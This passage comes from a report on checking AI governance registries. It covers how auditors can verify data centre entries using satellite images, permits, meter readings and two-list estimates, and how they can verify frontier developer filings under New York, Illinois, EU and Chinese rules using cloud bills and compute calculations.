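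| Power capacity | New halls or upgraded equipment | Cooling units, generator permits, grid connection | Capacity that nobody uses |
| Operator | A sale or a new management contract | Permits, the electricity account | A change that needs no new permit |
| Tenant | The end of a lease, a new customer | Company announcements | Secret leases |
| Chips inside | Replacement or sale | Metered electricity use | The chips' type, number and owner |

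A project that is never built can become either a stale entry or a ghost. Suppose Tarn Hill registers a second hall as "planned", with an opening date of June 2027. The entry is correct as long as the company intends to build. If Tarn Hill gives up and the hall is still listed as "planned", the entry is stale. If the registry's software changes the status to "operational" on the planned opening date, the entry becomes a ghost, because it describes a working hall that never existed. The office should ask for evidence, such as a meter reading, before it changes the status, and it should leave planned capacity out of the national total.

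One site can have several capacity figures, some much more certain than others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a working data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW for its computers. Epoch AI projects 351 MW by early 2028, and mentions a single report that the campus could eventually grow to 50 buildings. A registry needs separate fields for running capacity and capacity the owner plans, and neither should include expansions that are only rumoured.

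### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's public list of large AI data centres, *Data centers*, is a good test of what outsiders can establish. It covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land and finished the roof. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which gives their number and size.

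To estimate a site's power, the researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

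Results are not always so close. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice and expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. Where it could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But it had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at a new site could easily be larger. When researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

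Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

The number of chips is less certain than the power, because researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. The nearly 12 MW at Quarry Road could run 8,000 H100s or about 5,700 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which draw more power. Even if the auditor knows the chips are H100s, the power estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so an estimate of 8,000 chips is consistent with anything from 5,700 to 11,200. Images therefore wouldn't reveal that the owner had sold 2,000 chips, though they would reveal that the building was actually a furniture warehouse.

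An electricity meter is a better guide to how much the chips are being used. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity. Tarn Hill's site should therefore average about 10 to 13 MW, including cooling. If the utility's records show 4 MW, the building is probably running only 2,500 to 3,300 chips, or leaving many of them idle. A normal reading is weaker evidence that the chips are running, since other computers could be using the electricity.

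A data centre's exterior may not show how much computing power it holds. Epoch AI says that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Identifying the tenants is even harder, because cloud companies often keep their agreements with AI developers secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A regulator would need written instructions so that two analysts looking at the same roof count the same cooling units.

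### Desk checks for every entry and visits to a sample

Satellite images and permit records cost little, so an office can check every entry from a desk before it sends anyone out. Analysts start with satellite images of each address, then compare the entry with local permits, and then ask the utility for the size of the site's connection and its metered use. They sort the entries into those the evidence supports, those it contradicts and those it leaves unclear.

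Suppose a registry has 300 entries. The desk checks support 240, contradict 24 and leave 36 unclear. Inspectors visit all 24 contradicted entries, a random 12 of the unclear ones and a random 40 of the supported ones. At the earlier figure of about $3,000 a visit, these 76 visits would cost about $228,000.

Inspectors find no data centre at 18 of the 24 contradicted addresses. The other 6 have a real one, and the image was out of date. Of the 12 unclear entries sampled, 4 have no data centre. Each sampled entry stands for three, so about 12 of the 36 unclear entries are bad. At 2 of the 40 sampled sites that looked fine, the building is real but never held the chips in the entry. Each of these sites stands for six, which adds about 12 more bad entries. The estimate for the registry is 18 + 12 + 12, or 42 bad entries (14 per cent).

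An office that visited only the suspicious sites would have reported 30 bad entries, or 10 per cent. It would also have missed the kind of ghost entry that hides the most chips, because a smuggler with a real building can pass every desk check. The estimate of 12 bad entries among the 240 is rough. With 2 bad entries in a sample of 40, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 40.

### The European Union's database

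The European Union's energy-efficiency database is already an official list of data centres. Operators must report to it if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association, EUDCA. That is enough power for only about 340 H100s, so the threshold would include Tarn Hill and far smaller sites. Operators report every year on energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* notes that the energy and sustainability figures include yearly electricity and water use.

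About 770 data centres reported in the first round. That was roughly 36 per cent of the eligible sites, which the Commission's technical report estimated at more than 2,000, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The percentage depends on that estimate, and would be about half if 1,500 sites were eligible or less than a third if 2,500 were.

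Much of the gap may come from a slow start. Dietrich (2024), in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*, writes that the Commission introduced the database to operators on 6 September 2024, nine days before the deadline that EUDCA gives for the first reports. Operators needed an identification number from their national government, but governments did not yet have a way to issue one. The Commission told operators not to file without the number, so an auditor who treated every missing site as evasion would have accused companies that were following instructions.

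A European Commission regulation leaves reporting data centres to submit their own information to the database, and it is unclear whether anyone checks these filings against the sites. There is reason to expect errors, because Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round. A national authority could draw a random sample of the 770 and compare the declared power with meter readings.

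Outsiders would find this difficult because the public dashboard described in the European Commission's *Energy performance of data centres* presents aggregated data. A group such as Epoch AI cannot use it to match the sites on its own list to individual entries.

### The queue for the Texas grid

Unlike the European list, which is too short, a list in Texas is far too long. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a queue of large customers waiting to connect. In August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The requests totalled more than 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand.

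These are requests, and most describe sites that do not exist yet. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that many appear to be "phantom" requests from large cloud companies considering several sites. Suppose a company asks for a connection at five sites because it wants to build at one of them. All five requests are genuine, but if an official copied them into a registry of data centres, four would be ghosts, and the registry would show five times the capacity the company meant to build.

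lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's slides, shows how far requests can be from working computers. Of about 439 GW in the queue in May 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to draw power by March and observed only 3.9 GW in operation. The other requests are not all speculative, since many projects will take years to build. But even among approved projects, less than half of the capacity was in use, so an auditor should not read an approval as evidence of current size.

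On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in Texas. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what each project has to disclose, including expected electricity and water use, public subsidies and who owns or controls it. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, paused approvals for large data centres to start drawing power, and The National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause. During the pause, a satellite image could show a finished data centre that has no grid power.

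The audit covers only "Batch Zero", the first group of requests that ERCOT is studying together, as ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* explains. It therefore cannot give an error rate for the whole queue. In September ERCOT conditionally accepted 362 projects with 194.3 GW and excluded 373 with 302.2 GW, The National Law Review reports. (These add up to more than the 474 GW given for the whole queue in August, so the two counts cannot be directly comparable.)

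The 373 excluded projects may include serious ones that missed a deadline, since developers had to submit technical studies and other data by 10 July, according to ERCOT (2026). Weak paperwork was common even among the projects under review. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) reports that only about 18 per cent of 290 technical models were acceptable at first review, and that developers had a set time to correct deficient models.

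The audit relies mainly on documents. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* describes questionnaires, lists of supporting papers and sworn statements from developers and utilities, but mentions no site visits. The most useful item may be proof of "site control" (a right to use the land), which ERCOT's *Section 9.2.1.2(1) Attestation Form* (2026) requests. An auditor can compare that proof with the land registry. A developer that has asked for five connections but has rights to one plot probably intends to build only one data centre.

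The audit had produced no result by early December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) says that ERCOT plans to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December. By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects had responded. They had a strong incentive, since Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that a project that does not respond loses its place in Batch Zero. An AI regulator could get a similar response rate by making a grid connection depend on registration, but that wouldn't show that the answers are true.

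ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their responses, which would let outsiders check them. By 3 December, the developers of only six had indicated they were open to it. ERCOT then agreed to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates. This may reassure companies, but it makes the sites harder for others to find in satellite images.

### Estimating omissions from two lists

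A regulator can estimate how many data centres are missing from its registry if somebody compiles a second list without looking at the first. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the registry lists 300 data centres, analysts searching satellite images find 200, and 160 are on both lists. Of the sites the analysts found, 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, were registered. If the registry also holds 80 per cent of all the sites in the country, its 300 entries imply a total of 375:

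estimated total = registered × found by imagery / on both lists = 300 × 200 / 160 = 375

The calculation has to leave out entries with no data centre behind them. In the earlier example, the visits suggested that 30 of the 300 entries were of this kind. Removing them doesn't change the 160 matches, because a building that doesn't exist can't appear in an image. The estimate therefore falls to 270 × 200 / 160, or about 338. The other 12 ghosts stay in the count because their buildings exist, even though their chips do not.

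About 68 real data centres are then missing from the registry. The analysts have already located 40 of them, so about 28 are on neither list. The registry still holds about 80 per cent of real sites, because the ghosts had inflated the number of entries and the estimated total in the same proportion. Chance alone would give a range of about 323 to 352 for the total, but wrong assumptions can cause much larger errors.

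Both lists must use the same date and the same definition of a site. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner, but a registry might list each building separately. If poor addresses make analysts miss 10 of the 160 matches, the estimate rises from 338 to 360. If 10 of the 200 sites in the images are warehouses, the estimate should be about 321. Analysts must also remove sites too small to need registration from the second list, which is difficult near the threshold because the power estimates are so rough.

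The formula also assumes that being registered makes a site neither easier nor harder to find. This assumption fails if analysts use the registry to decide where to look. In the example, they confirmed 240 entries when they had the addresses but found only 160 of those sites when they searched without them. Counting all 240 as matches would lengthen the second list to 280 sites and lower the estimated total from 338 to 315, so the number of sites that seem to be missing would fall from 68 to 45. Relying on news can have a similar effect, because a company that announces its data centre may also be more likely to register it. Epoch AI's list could have this problem because Epoch AI finds many of its sites through announcements and press reports.

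A third list, such as a utility's record of large connections, can help test this assumption. Suppose it contains 80 registered data centres and 20 unregistered ones. If the analysts found 60 of the 80 but only 6 of the 20, they are much better at finding registered sites, and the two-list estimate is too low.

Size can cause the same error, because large sites are easier to see and their owners are more likely to have lawyers who know the rules. Suppose the 270 real registered sites consist of 162 large and 108 small ones. The analysts found 160 large sites, 144 of them registered, and 40 small sites, 16 of them registered. Calculating each group separately gives 180 large sites and 270 small ones, or 450 in total, compared with 338 when the groups are combined. The estimated number missing from the registry rises from 68 to 180. The regulator should therefore calculate each size group separately,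 although with only 16 matches, the number of small sites could be from about 180 to 350.

Small sites can matter a great deal. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Tarn Hill's 8,000 chips need only about an eighth of 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run.

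Comparing the two lists cannot reveal sites that have no chance of appearing on either. If 50 operators put their servers in old factories, hide the cooling equipment and never register, the estimate in the example is still 450. Chip sales provide a separate check, because hidden data centres still need chips. Epoch AI estimates from sales that its list held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The share missing from the list was therefore probably between 21 and 70 per cent.

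## Checking a registry of developers

An inspector learns less from visiting a developer than from visiting a data centre, because a developer is a legal entity that can train its models wherever it can rent machines. Suppose a company called Larkfield Models registers an office in Manhattan. An inspector might find it full of engineers, while the models train in Iowa on a cloud provider's chips. Or the inspector might find only a receptionist who forwards mail for hundreds of companies, because Larkfield's staff all work from home. Neither visit would prove whether Larkfield trains models. The address still matters, since a regulator needs somewhere to send an order, but the auditor has to confirm four other claims.

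| Claim | Evidence from outside the developer | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists in law | Company register, tax authority | A dormant company whose papers are in order |
| The named people control it | Investors' and lenders' copies of their contracts | An owner who hides behind a nominee |
| It develops the model | The cloud provider's records of training jobs | A parent company that makes the decisions |
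| It crosses the legal threshold | Cloud bills, audited group accounts | A second cloud provider, an undisclosed affiliate |

Control can differ from ownership. If an investor holds 4 per cent of Larkfield's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the investor has 29 per cent of the votes. A list of owners of at least 5 per cent of the equity would omit that investor. The auditor therefore needs the voting agreements as well as the list of shareholders.

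Several companies can also have a claim to the same model. One may train it, another may adapt it for hospitals and a third may sell it under its own brand. A company's name on a chatbot's website shows only that it offers the service. To identify the developer, the auditor can ask who employs the engineers, who ordered the training run and who holds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

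### Shell companies and outdated owners

A ghost entry in a developer registry can have genuine incorporation papers. Larkfield might be a shell with a bank account and no engineers, while a sister company trains the model. The regulator would then send its orders and fines to a company that has no access to the model and no money to pay. A dormant company that registers to impress investors is also a ghost entry, because it was never a developer.

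Entries for real developers become outdated through ordinary business changes. If Larkfield merges into a larger company, the entry names a company that no longer legally exists. If a new owner buys Larkfield, the entry lists the wrong people. If an affiliate that rents the machines changes its name, the auditor may fail to match the affiliate's cloud bills to the filing.

A developer can also retire the only model that qualified it for the registry. Under New York's RAISE Act, the developer would still be a "frontier developer", because the definition covers anyone who has trained a model above the threshold. But the duty to file applies only to large developers that develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state. The Act's section on disclosure statements has no procedure for leaving the list, so a company could remain on it after its duty to file had ended.

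### Checking every registrant

A registry of the largest developers may be too short for sampling to save much work. If it has 15 entries and one is bad, an auditor who checks 14 has a 93 per cent chance of including the bad one, so the auditor must check all 15 to reach 95 per cent. Even if three of the 15 are bad, the auditor must check nine to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

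The registries in force will probably be about this short. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that Illinois's law, which has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's, will cover only a handful of developers at first. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of registrants should grow more slowly, because one developer can have several models and developers with little revenue don't have to register.

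Checking all 15 entries removes sampling error, so if two are found to be bad, the bad share found is 13 per cent with no sampling margin. But the auditor can still be fooled into passing a bad entry. If each check recognises 70 per cent of bad entries, adding a second check by different people with different evidence raises the figure to 91 per cent, provided that the two checks fail independently. At two weeks per file, checking 15 developers twice would take one person about 60 weeks. Paying for this work would be a small expense for companies with more than $500 million in revenue each.

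### Sampling inside a file

Sampling is still useful within each developer's file, which may contain thousands of claims and records. Suppose Larkfield lists 60 affiliates, and the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong entry if six are wrong. The sample-size formula gives 23 checks. Each file needs its own sample, because a clean result for Larkfield doesn't show whether another developer's affiliates are listed correctly.

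The auditor should check every affiliate with substantial revenue and sample only the rest, because a sample could miss a large error. New York's revenue test adds together the revenue of the developer and all its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. If Larkfield and its 60 declared affiliates earned $460 million last year, an error of $40 million could decide whether Larkfield has to register.

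To find an affiliate that Larkfield left out, the auditor has to start from another list, such as the subsidiaries in the group's audited accounts or the companies that paid the cloud bills. An undeclared company that paid for 5 million hours of computing would need an explanation.

### Testing a filing against cloud bills

Cloud providers usually charge by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour. An auditor can convert chip-hours into training compute:

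operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second

An H100 running at the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million, which should be easy to find in a company's accounts.

Suppose Larkfield claims that it used 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, which would put the model below New York's threshold. The auditor can check this claim against the model's size and training data, and against the provider's job records. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. With 400 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10^25. The provider's job records show 50 million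 chip-hours of training, which gives the same figure.

But Larkfield's bills show 90 million chip-hours. The company says the other 40 million went to answering customers' questions and to small experiments. For the model to reach the threshold, about 19.4 million of those hours, or 49 per cent, would have to be hidden training. The auditor can draw chip-hours at random from the 40 million and look up the job each belongs to. With a hidden share that large, five draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one hour of hidden training.

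The auditor must also recognise a training job labelled as customer service. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas customer traffic tends to rise and fall over the day. If the auditor recognises only 70 per cent of the disguised jobs, eight draws are enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

The conversion is only approximate. If each chip performed between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50 million chip-hours would give between 5.4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations. That whole range is below the threshold, but the range for a run of 65 million chip-hours would extend above it. The auditor would then need the developer's own measurements of how efficiently the run used the chips.

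Very small bills can rule out a run above the threshold. An H100's highest rated speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, which it approaches only with low-precision arithmetic. Even at that speed, 12 million chip-hours provide only 8.6 × 10^25 operations. The bills clear Larkfield only if the auditor has seen all of them and Larkfield has no chips of its own. They must also go back far enough, because New York's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

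### Keeping compute records confidential

Developers have good reason to keep these records private. A rival who saw Larkfield's monthly chip-hours could estimate when its next model would be ready and how large it would be. The provider's contract may also forbid it to disclose the records.

The auditor could read the records at the provider's premises and tell the regulator only whether the total passes the threshold, and by roughly how much. The provider would keep a dated copy in case of a dispute. The auditor, rather than the provider, should choose which jobs to examine, because some cloud providers own shares in developers that rent from them and would lose money if those developers got into trouble.

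New York law only partly protects developers' filings from public release. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate exempts safety-incident reports and assessments of the risks of internal use from the state's public-records law. The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so only the general protection for trade secrets could keep compute records attached to one confidential. An office that wants to see cloud bills should settle how they will be protected before it asks for them, or developers will probably resist.

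### Registries with many small developers

Random sampling becomes worthwhile again if a law covers small companies. Suppose a country requires everyone who trains or adapts a model for sale to register, and 2,000 companies do. The auditor checks the 15 largest and a random sample of the other 1,985. If 5 per cent of the small companies' entries are bad, 58 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Estimating that share to within three percentage points takes 185 checks.

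Checks on small developers can also be simpler. The auditor might look up the company, ask the tax authority whether it trades, try the product and confirm with a cloud provider that the company rents machines. Many small companies close within a few years, so a registry of small developers would probably have more stale entries than a list of large ones. It could also attract ghosts if registration brought a benefit such as free computing time, just as money may have attracted ghosts among Uganda's charities.

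### Who has to check the filings

Four governments run schemes that identify developers or their models. None of them clearly requires an official to check every filing against evidence the developer doesn't control.

| Scheme | What one entry stands for | When the developer must update it | Duty to check that the filing is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | One large developer | Every two years, or after a material change | None stated for disclosure statements |
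| Illinois, SB 315 | One large developer | Every year | Yearly outside audit from 2028, but of safety compliance |
| European Union, AI Act | One large general-purpose model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, for a new model | No routine check; the European Commission can investigate |
| China, generative AI rules | One service for the public | Within ten working days of a change | Officials check that the papers are complete and reportedly test the service |

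#### New York

Official announcements gave two start dates for New York's registry. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Filing began when the portal opened on 10 November, but the section of the law that requires disclosure statements takes effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor therefore shouldn't count a developer missing from the list in December 2026 as an omission.

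A disclosure statement must give the developer's identity, every name it does business under, its main address, any offices in New York, and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only those who own at least half of it, so one whose largest shareholder has 49 per cent would not have to list any owners.

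A filing doesn't have to include the model's name, its training compute or the group's revenue, although the last two determine who has to file. DIGIT, the office that runs the registry, could ask for them, because developers must provide all the information it requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad.

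DIGIT must review developers' incident reports, but the Act doesn't require it to review their disclosure statements. The Act also gives DIGIT no express power to enter offices or demand cloud bills. A new rule could require more records, though, and the Department of Financial Services, to which DIGIT belongs, may have powers under other laws. Whoever registers a developer must confirm that they have authority to act for it, according to the National Law Review, but this is only their own statement. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks, Infobae reports, but reviewing frameworks is different from checking who owns a company.

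The penalty for false information is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to correct it, after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. If a large developer fails to submit a "compliant document", the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A court might apply these larger penalties to a false disclosure statement, but the Act is unclear on this. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

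WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that DIGIT had only just made its first full-time hire in September, though other department staff were already working on the law and more were due to join. But the Act makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so DIGIT could probably pay for checks from this common fund without letting any developer choose its own auditor.

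#### Illinois

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement of their identity, owners, contacts and fees. If developers fail to report changes between filings, yearly filing should keep ownership lists more current than New York's two-year cycle. For a private company that often raises money, the list of large owners could plausibly go out of date at a rate of 50 per cent a year. At that rate, the earlier staleness formula gives an average stale share of 21 per cent in Illinois and 37 per cent in New York.

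From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, publish a redacted summary of the findings and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

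That is true of safety practices, but the audit covers compliance with the developer's safety framework, and the published summaries of the law don't mention checking the owners or contacts in the yearly statement. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Still, an auditor who tests a framework for "frontier models" needs to know which models qualify, and could use compute records to look for any the developer left out. The Act includes rules on access for these audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois could ask the same auditor to confirm the ownership list, at little extra cost.

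#### The European Union and China

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations. The Commission publishes a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk. Because a developer can give notice before training ends, it could abandon the run after notifying the Commission of a model that never existed.

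The Act doesn't require the Commission to verify each notification. If a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, the Commission has to assess the argument. Otherwise it can decide whether to request documents or test the model. It can also add a model that nobody notified. A developer that gives incorrect information in reply to a request can be fined 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far stronger deterrent than New York's daily penalty.

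China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require providers to file details of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing follows rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, which give officials 30 working days to register a complete filing. A provider that files false documents can lose its registration and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

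In practice the review goes beyond paperwork. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were testing models' answers, particularly on politically sensitive subjects. An invented service would probably fail such a test, but passing it doesn't show who trained the model, on which machines or with how much compute. Chinese providers must also cancel their filing within 20 working days of ending a service, whereas New York's section has no exit procedure.

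China's list is long enough to sample. It had 302 services at the end of 2024, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Because each entry is a service, a company with ten services is ten times as likely to be picked in a single random draw as a company with one. An auditor who wants to estimate the share of false companies, rather than false services, has to correct for this or first combine each company's entries.

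#### Comparing the lists

New York and Illinois could check their lists against each other for omissions because their thresholds are the same. A developer that files in Illinois but not in New York may have forgotten to file there, or may have no model operating in New York. Agreement between the lists would be weak evidence that either is complete, because a developer's legal department probably handles both filings, and a company that hides from one state would also hide from the other. The two-list method used for data centres would therefore underestimate the number of missing developers.

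The auditor can also compare New York's registry with the EU's list, which has a lower threshold. Any model that passes 10^26 operations has also passed 10^25, so a New York registrant that offers such a model in Europe should have notified the Commission. If the model isn't on the European list, the auditor can ask why. Cloud providers' records would be better for finding developers that avoid every registry, because a company that doesn't register still has to get computing power somewhere.
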